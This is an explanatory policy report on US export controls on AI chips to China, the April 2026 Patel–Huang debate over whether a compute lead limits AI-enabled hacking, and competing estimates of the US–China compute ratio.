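# The compute ratio as a basis for US chip export controls on China, and whether a lead of months matters for offensive AI

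## What is the argument that a compute lead limits offensive AI?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. One of the reasons supporters give concerns offensive AI, meaning the use of AI models to attack an opponent, above all by breaking into computers. They argue that a country with far more of these chips than its rival will build models with dangerous abilities first and can run many more copies of them.

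AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, and companies use them in two stages. In training, the chips process huge quantities of text and other data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or do tasks for users. The processing power used in either stage is usually called compute. A company with more chips can do more of both, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk. But a chip can't run one model while it is training another.

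Agents have made inference more important. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent pursues a task through many steps, using software tools. For example, it might read some code, run a test, look at the result and try something else. Each agent is a running copy of a model, so its owner can start more agents without training the model again. The number of chips available limits how many can run at once.

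All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. A zero-day is a flaw of this kind that the people who could fix it don't yet know about. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender who finds it can write a patch, a correction that everyone who runs the software then has to install. Attackers and defenders search for these flaws in the same way, so much depends on who finds one first.

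Hacking dominates the discussion of offensive AI partly because the models are already good at it. Only a few specialists used to have the expertise to find and exploit software flaws, and AI models have sharply cut the cost and skill required, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a security programme announcement from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Hacking also requires no laboratory or materials, so an AI agent can do the whole job on a computer. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. IAPS considers the central risk to be that defenders will fail to keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate their work and face fewer obstacles in doing so.

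The argument concerns China because Washington already regards Chinese hackers as a serious threat. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls China "especially brazen" in its operations against American targets. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to carry out parts of the operation. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number, according to Defence Matters, a European news site. The group used Claude, an American model, so the episode is evidence that states will use agents for hacking, but it is little evidence about Chinese chips.

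### The exchange of 15 April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

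Eight days later, in *Jensen Huang*, an episode of his interview podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive why the company should be allowed to sell AI chips to China. The two argued for about 40 minutes, according to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026). Patel said at the start that he did not know what he thought and was playing devil's advocate, as he had when he argued the other side with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who supports the controls. Huang had a stake in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips.

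Patel made three claims. The first was that separate controls on chipmaking machines keep Chinese factories on an older manufacturing process, and he cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has. That figure leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent, so a ratio that included them would be different. The second was that more compute lets American laboratories reach a given ability first, which gives them time to prepare. For example, Anthropic could hold Mythos back while American companies patched their software. The third was that once China has a comparable model, the compute available for inference determines how many AI hackers there are, and a million are much more dangerous than a thousand.

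### The argument, premise by premise

Patel was speaking and did not lay out his argument in steps. Arranged in order, it starts with one premise about the controls and then splits into separate lines of argument.

1. Export controls leave China with less AI compute than it would otherwise have, and so raise the compute ratio (US compute divided by Chinese compute).

Branch one is about time:

2. A higher ratio of training compute brings American laboratories to a dangerous ability some months before Chinese ones.
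3. The laboratory that arrives first keeps the model from attackers and gives it to defenders.
4. Defenders use those months to fix enough flaws that a Chinese model of equal ability does markedly less damage when it arrives.

Branch two is about numbers:

5. Once China has such a model, a higher ratio of inference compute means that it can run fewer agents at the same time, relative to the United States.
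6. Fewer agents do less harm.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, treats the case for staying ahead as Amodei's argument too, and judges it coherent but dependent on many assumptions. That seems right, although the branches do not all depend on the same assumptions. If Chinese laboratories could match an American model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation, premise 2 would be in doubt, but premise 5 would still hold because a copied model needs chips to run on. If a few dozen agents were enough to do most of the damage, premise 6 would fail and the argument would depend entirely on the head start.

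Patel's numbers are also not quite consistent. He compares a million agents with a thousand, a ratio of a thousand to one, but the compute ratio he had just cited was ten to one. If both countries ran the same model equally efficiently and gave it the same share of their chips, a million American agents would face a hundred thousand Chinese ones. That many AI hackers would be much less obviously tolerable than a thousand.

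### What Huang denied

Huang's most direct reply was that China already has enough compute. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, of a type that is abundant in China, and that China had passed the threshold needed for the use Patel feared. He repeated the point in May, calling China's supply "more than ample" for its national security needs, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. This contradicts premise 2, since a laboratory that has all the compute it needs is not waiting for chips. If the threshold covers running the agents as well as training the model, it also contradicts premise 6, because more agents would add nothing past a certain number.

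Patel had already granted that China could train a Mythos eventually, but his claim was about when it would. Pressed further, he dropped the idea of a threshold and said that "any marginal compute is helpful", because more compute trains a better model and runs more copies of it. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, agrees with him, arguing that armies, like every other user of compute, will find uses for as much as they can get.

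The refinement answers Huang, but it doesn't set a threshold for how much compute has to be kept from China. Each chip withheld delays a Chinese Mythos and removes some agents, but the argument doesn't establish how large either effect is. "Every chip helps" could be true whether the controls caused a delay of two years or two days.

Huang's second objection was that energy makes up for weak chips. He said China has plenty of power and empty data centres, so it can wire together four or ten times as many older chips and get the same result. He was disputing premise 1 by denying that losing access to the best chips leaves China short of compute. The engineering is partly sound, since AI work can be divided across many chips and cheap electricity makes inefficient ones tolerable. But spare power doesn't increase the supply of chips, and Patel kept asking whether Chinese factories could make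 enough processors and enough of the fast memory that sits beside them. Huang said that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had shipped "millions", but that figure isn't enough to work out their total compute. Patel also pointed out that the energy argument can be used against Huang, because a country with spare power and too few chips can put every imported chip straight to work.

In response to this objection, Smith asks why AI companies pay such a premium for Nvidia's chips if cheap older ones work just as well. Huang said in the interview that Nvidia's chips are easier to program and have more software built around them. Even if that is true, a Chinese laboratory would gain the same advantage by buying them.

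A longer-term objection to premise 1 is that bans push China to build its own chip industry, so controls that raise the ratio today may lower it later. Milton Mueller, who has no chips to sell, also argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears by driving Chinese firms to local suppliers. Patel did not deny that China might eventually out-manufacture everyone, but he said the next few years were the critical ones. Premise 1 therefore needs a date, since someone could accept it for 2027 and reject it for 2035.

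Huang's third argument was about algorithms. He said that chip technology improves by about 25% a year, while clever computer science can improve performance tenfold, and that China has many AI researchers. This again challenges premise 2, and also premise 5, since a more efficient model lets the same chips run more agents. ChinaTalk replies that inventing algorithms itself takes compute. One could add that a method both countries learn leaves the ratio unchanged, so only improvements that one side keeps to itself would close the gap. Huang also said that Chinese researchers are ingenious because they are "limited in compute", which Smith reads as giving up the claim that they have enough.

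Huang also wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk and to agree on what not to use AI for. This challenges an assumption behind both branches, that people in China would use such a model against American targets, but it does not contradict any of the six premises. ChinaTalk calls the hope "willfully naïve" and notes that an understanding on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping lasted about three months.

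Huang barely contested the value of being first. He said the United States should always be ahead and have more compute, and he put American compute at 100 times that of anywhere else. When Patel described a Chinese company reaching the next Mythos before anyone else, Huang agreed that this would not be good, but he argued that an enormous lead can survive some sales. He therefore left premises 3 and 4 almost unchallenged, though premise 4 looks like one of the weaker ones. Fortune (2026) reported in the week after the Mythos announcement that AI was finding flaws far faster than companies could patch them. ChinaTalk agrees with Patel about the million hackers but doubts that a first mover's edge in software lasts long, since armed forces can respond by cutting their networks off from the internet.

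### Who else makes the argument

The thinking predates Mythos. Ben Buchanan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group arrived there in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important. One of them was Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. *China’s own Mythos is coming*, his April 2026 article in the Financial Times, sets out branch one almost in full. McGuire wrote that Chinese models trail by about seven months, so the US has about that long to harden its systems, and that tighter controls could extend this to 18 months or more. He argued that each extra month would allow another bank, hospital or power grid to be secured. He does not discuss the number of agents.

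Amodei drew the same inference in May. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, he put Chinese models six to 12 months behind Anthropic's and said that "roughly that amount of time" remained to fix the flaws. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that develop those models. That month it also published *2028* (2026), a policy paper that names compute as the most important ingredient in developing AI.

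David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", also accepts that a lead of months matters and that defenders should use it, but he doesn't conclude that the United States should sell China fewer chips. In May, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he predicted that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and urged Americans to scan and patch their software at once. In June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He was arguing against regulating American AI companies, and while in office he had pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, as 80,000 Hours notes.

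In remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang again argued that a complete ban on chip sales to China would spur the country's own chip industry, but he accepted that sales need national security limits, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

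## What do the US controls forbid, and what have they let through?

The limits that Huang accepted in December have changed almost every year since 2022, and not every change has made them stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, decides which goods need a licence and how it will judge applications. An exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", but officials may well approve an application under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore loosen the controls a great deal while keeping every chip on the list of goods that need a licence, as it did in January 2026.

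### Limits on the chip, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of goods for supercomputers and advanced chip factories. It also barred American people and companies from helping such factories, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, a legal briefing. The rules covered many foreign goods that depend on American technology. Otherwise they would have had little effect, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

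The first rule covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). It also limited performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers couldn't get the same processing power by combining many small chips.

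BIS measures a chip's calculating speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit in 2023 was 4,800.

Before the 2023 rule, a company in Beijing could order chips through a subsidiary in another country. The rule also required a licence, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

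In December 2024 BIS targeted what China needs to make its own AI chips, tightening the controls on chipmaking tools and adding high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. HBM is a good target because a processor does little work while it waits for data, and because almost all HBM came from two South Korean companies and one American one.

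### Reversals in 2025

Five days before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. It also covered the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers that training produces. The rule would have exempted small orders from the licence requirement, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

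They never had to, because that May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the replacement took 18 months and that exporters could not be sure in the meantime which parts of the old rule still applied.

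The administration also changed its mind about the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay under the 2023 limits. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's TPP, but its memory is fast, which makes it much better at running models than at training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and they discouraged companies from buying it.

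The H20 exposed a weakness in TPP as a measure. TPP is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, but inference often depends more on how fast the memory can supply data. While the H20 was freely available, the controls did more to slow China's training of models than to limit how many agents it could run.

### The January 2026 rule: a compute ratio in law

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory. BIS implemented the policy on 15 January 2026 by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new ceiling was a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit and just above the MI325X's 20,919. BIS also capped memory speed and limited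 the review to chips already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit the limits.

One of the conditions is a compute ratio written into law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must show that the total TPP of a chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the date the chip first went on sale to those customers to the date of the application. If they had received a million H200s by then, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau.

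That gives a minimum ratio of two to one, but only for cumulative deliveries of a single product. It excludes the newer chips that American companies can buy and Chinese companies can't, so the ratio of all chips in use could be much higher. It also excludes Huawei's chips and those that Chinese companies rent or smuggle, which would lower the ratio. Because the count starts at the chip's launch, Chinese buyers could in principle receive in a few months half as many chips as Americans had bought over several years.

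BIS's stated purpose for its conditions is also modest. It wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Patel's argument to Huang requires much more than staying ahead, because he was defending a lead of about ten to one. Exports that fully comply with the January rule could still eliminate most of that lead.

The other conditions mostly protect American buyers or exclude military users. Exports must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must give BIS a list of customers in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely, and confirm that no military or intelligence user will have access.

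The easier terms apply only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200 for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. ChinaTalk, citing a House disclosure of 19 November, reported that TikTok's owner ByteDance and the e-commerce company Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

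Licensed sales also depend on whether Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips. When BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported Sacks's statement that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy. The sales were supposed to keep Chinese companies using American chips, and a government that wants them to buy from Huawei has an obvious reason to refuse. The companies seem keener, judging by the applications for sites outside China. On 30 November 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times mentioned a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, without saying who had ordered it. One analyst told the paper that companies planning to run models on the H200 would have to revise their plans. Beijing may therefore have done as much as the 50% cap to limit the number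 of H200s in China, though there is little public evidence on this.

### Renting instead of buying

All of these rules governed the movement of chips, so a Chinese company could still use chips that it didn't own and that stayed outside China. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could import Nvidia's chips lawfully and then sell time on them to a company in Beijing, which would send data and receive results over the internet.

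The 2023 rule required a licence for chips going abroad "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters but didn't say whether that included renting, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS had earlier advised cloud companies that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's alert. The gap existed before the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn in May 2025, although a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Indian newspaper Mint traces it to that withdrawal. It is more accurate to say that the withdrawal signalled to companies that they could safely use the gap. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and by late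 2026 estimates of the rented share of China's AI compute ranged from about a fifth to a quarter.

BIS had long been preparing a rule on renting, and a scandal at Nvidia seems to have forced its release. In November 2026 Huang briefly lost his post over allegations that included an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, some American media called her a suspected Chinese spy, a claim that the news agency AFP could not verify. Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed that the company is under criminal investigation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal.

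Commerce was also under suspicion, since critics accused its secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling a crackdown on smuggling. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.)

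### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. If the centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

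The threshold is 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's lawyers worked out how much hardware that is:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small cluster by the standards of a leading laboratory, and ChinaTalk points out that it is small enough for the rule to cover large inference deployments as well as training runs. An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected firms. That would be a poor way to train a large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. Separate agents can run on separate clusters, so anyone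 who uses this gap will probably use it to run models.

As in the 2023 rule, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The rule also covers Macau, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it extends to customers that train or provide models for companies in any of these countries.

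Chip suppliers have to do much of the checking. A supplier must find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product to show a user next. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), it covers only systems that don't generate content, and the company has to file a submission with BIS. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train a language model, and an inspector can't tell from looking at the building which they are doing. McGuire, who made the case for controls in the Financial Times in April,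 warned that a broad reading of the exemption would make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ByteDance and Alibaba, which rent heavily in Malaysia, do both kinds of work. DayOne, the company with the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

BIS also acted against smuggling through third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. They are exempt if the recipient is headquartered in the US and they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The other summaries probably omit it because the 2023 rule already required a licence there.

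A third part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foreign factories could previously clear some of these chips by certifying them themselves, but BIS has removed several of the ways to do so. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, says that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi.

The controls do not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese laboratory could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. The US government could also cut off a supplier in Virginia more easily than one in Johor.

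Companies that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline for some of these operators as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Companies that neither get a licence nor drop the customers risk fines, criminal charges or trade blacklisting, Mint reports. BIS has not said what criteria it will use, but data centre operators in the region expect licences to be hard to get.

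### Authority and enforcement

BIS now maintains that some of this renting was already illegal because the 2023 phrase "for an entity" covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past arrangements "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to cloud companies. The claim still helps BIS, since an operator who may have broken the law has a strong reason to cooperate.

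The bureau may also lack the power to regulate renting at all. Its powers come from a 2018 law on exports, and a data centre selling computing time exports nothing in the ordinary sense. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend that law, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said on 29 November that he expected bipartisan support in the next Congress for legislation on chip exports.

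Enforcement depends on very few people. In 2025 BIS had eight export-control officers abroad, only one of them in South-East Asia. Mint reports that the total will reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Officers can also be deceived. According to an American indictment, an officer inspecting a company's servers at a South-East Asian warehouse in December 2025 saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. Prosecutors allege that the real servers, worth at least $510 million, had gone to China.

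Within days of the rule's release, Trump helped get Huang reinstated at Nvidia, and ChinaTalk now considers it uncertain whether Commerce will enforce the rule. But Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also said that sales of next-generation chips would face stricter procedures.

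## How much more AI compute does the United States have than China?

In their interview, Patel put the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about ten to one, while Huang said the United States had a hundred times as much as anywhere else. In October a Washington think tank put the ratio at sixteen to one. The figures differ partly because smugglers hide their chips and cloud companies rarely say who rents theirs, but mostly because people are comparing different things. One ratio compares all the chips each country is using, another only those made this year, and a third only those used for training, which leaves out the chips that run finished models.

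### How many chips China has

Analysts convert different kinds of chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. The unit ignores memory, software and breakdowns. It probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because their software often malfunctions, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

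In April 2026 two writers at ChinaTalk estimated China's compute without seeing each other's numbers. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counted the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
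|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |

The import figure is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. H20s make up about half of it. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the Chinese-made total.

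The smuggling figure is much less certain. Zakaria took an earlier estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and ran a simulation for 2025, drawing a random value for each unknown from a plausible range 200,000 times. The median for 2025 was 240,000, but it rose 30% to 312,000 after news broke of a criminal case over an alleged plot by executives of the American server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. For rented chips, he combined known data centres with guesses about others and a multiplier for those nobody has found, and he calls the resulting estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, but none would tell him.

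His colleague Nick Corvino, in ChinaTalk's companion article of the same title, estimated China's chip stock from what its AI systems do. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Assuming that deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000. For training, he started from the chip-hours that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised them by half, because he suspects laboratories under-report. Scaling this up to include all other Chinese developers added 128,000 chips, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, which gives a total stock of 2.8 million.

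The near-exact agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks. The 20% share of chips in use comes from conversations and common estimates, and Corvino says that 10% would have given 5.6 million and 30% would have given 1.9 million. He also seems to count some idle chips twice, because his 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests, yet he divides it by the share of chips in use. If he divided only the compute in active use, roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents with training averaged over the year, he would get about 1.4 million. The demand count establishes that China needs something like half a million H100-equivalents, but the rest of its estimate depends on how many chips are idle.

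Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations into missing or diverted chips, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, accounted for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that may be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the chips each one handles, which gave 700,000.

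The assumed detection rate matters most, and the researchers let it range from 10% to 80%. They disagree with Zakaria more about which chips were smuggled than about how many, since they think about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells. Trade records also suggest that smuggling is extensive. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

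The Institute for Progress, which wants tighter controls, published a larger total in October 2026. It put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post. About 1 million of the 4.6 million was rented. Smuggled chips made up another fifth, or roughly 900,000, based on the Institute's percentages as reported in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The remaining 2.7 million or so consisted of Chinese-made chips and legal imports.

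Industry figures from China offer a partial check on that remainder. The market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 exaflops of AI compute in China for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the Chinese totals for 16-bit operations. An H100 performs 990 trillion such operations per second, so the projection equals 2.6 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese industry count might well leave out chips that are smuggled or abroad, so its match with the remainder is encouraging, though it may be partly luck.

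The rented share is less certain. Zakaria's April figure and the Institute's October figure are both about 1 million H100-equivalents. But according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which uses Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 0.7 million between January and October. Either Zakaria's figure was too high or the Institute's is too low. The Institute expected renting to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before the November rule. If the rule only stopped the growth, the forecast total would fall from 8.8 million to about 7 million.

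### The ratio of chips in use

To estimate American compute, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with Epoch AI's estimate that the main chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. It subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave hold much of this, along with a group of other buyers. Dividing the 16 million by ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China gives a ratio of 5.7, or about six to one.

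The American total of 16 million has errors in both directions. It is too low because it leaves out American companies that buy chips only for their own use. But some of the other buyers it counts may not be American, and it includes chips that cloud companies rent to Chinese customers, which also count toward China's total. Subtracting all of the roughly one million rented chips would lower the ratio to 5.4. The uncertainty about China's total matters more, because the range around ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million means the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 9.

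A newer count by Epoch AI, based on customs records and production data, shows that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI compute between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10%, a ratio of a little over seven to one, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. Epoch counts chips by where they were delivered, so a server in Johor isn't part of China's share even if a company in Beijing has rented it. A million rented H100-equivalents would be 3% or 4% of the world's total, and counting them as China's brings the ratio back to between five and six to one. Six to one therefore seems a fair central figure for processing power in use.

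People also cite a ratio of about three to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China for 2025. These figures count chips regardless of speed, and CSIS notes that the gap in compute is larger. The Institute for Progress also arrived at 4.6 million, but the match is a coincidence because the Institute was counting H100-equivalents a year later.

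All the ratios except the CSIS one measure processing speed, which is a better measure for training than for inference. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each small piece of text. The calculations for each piece are quick, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model can write. Nvidia rates the H20's memory at 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by processing speed but as about 1.2 by memory speed.

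China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Zakaria counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but measured by memory speed they would count as nearly 1.8 million. Using that figure raises China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.4 million and lowers the ratio from six to one to less than four to one. This correction is rough because it leaves the figures for every other chip on both sides unchanged. Huawei's chips would not narrow the gap much further, so China's smaller deficit for inference comes mainly from the H20s. The Institute for Progress calculates that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% faster memory, so Huawei is, if anything, further behind on memory.

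### Why others say 10, 16 or 100

The largest ratios compare a single year's production. American companies have been buying chips so fast that their share of new compute is well above their share of the total. Banyan Hill reports that their share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on how one counts Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can calculate with 4-bit numbers. The B300, a Blackwell chip, does this three times as fast as 8-bit work, but Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older ones can't do it. If American companies made full use of 4-bit calculation, the ratio would be near 49. Both figures assume that China imports and smuggles no chips, and they leave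 out rented compute. They describe how far China would fall behind in a year if it had to rely on its own factories, but China also gets compute from abroad.

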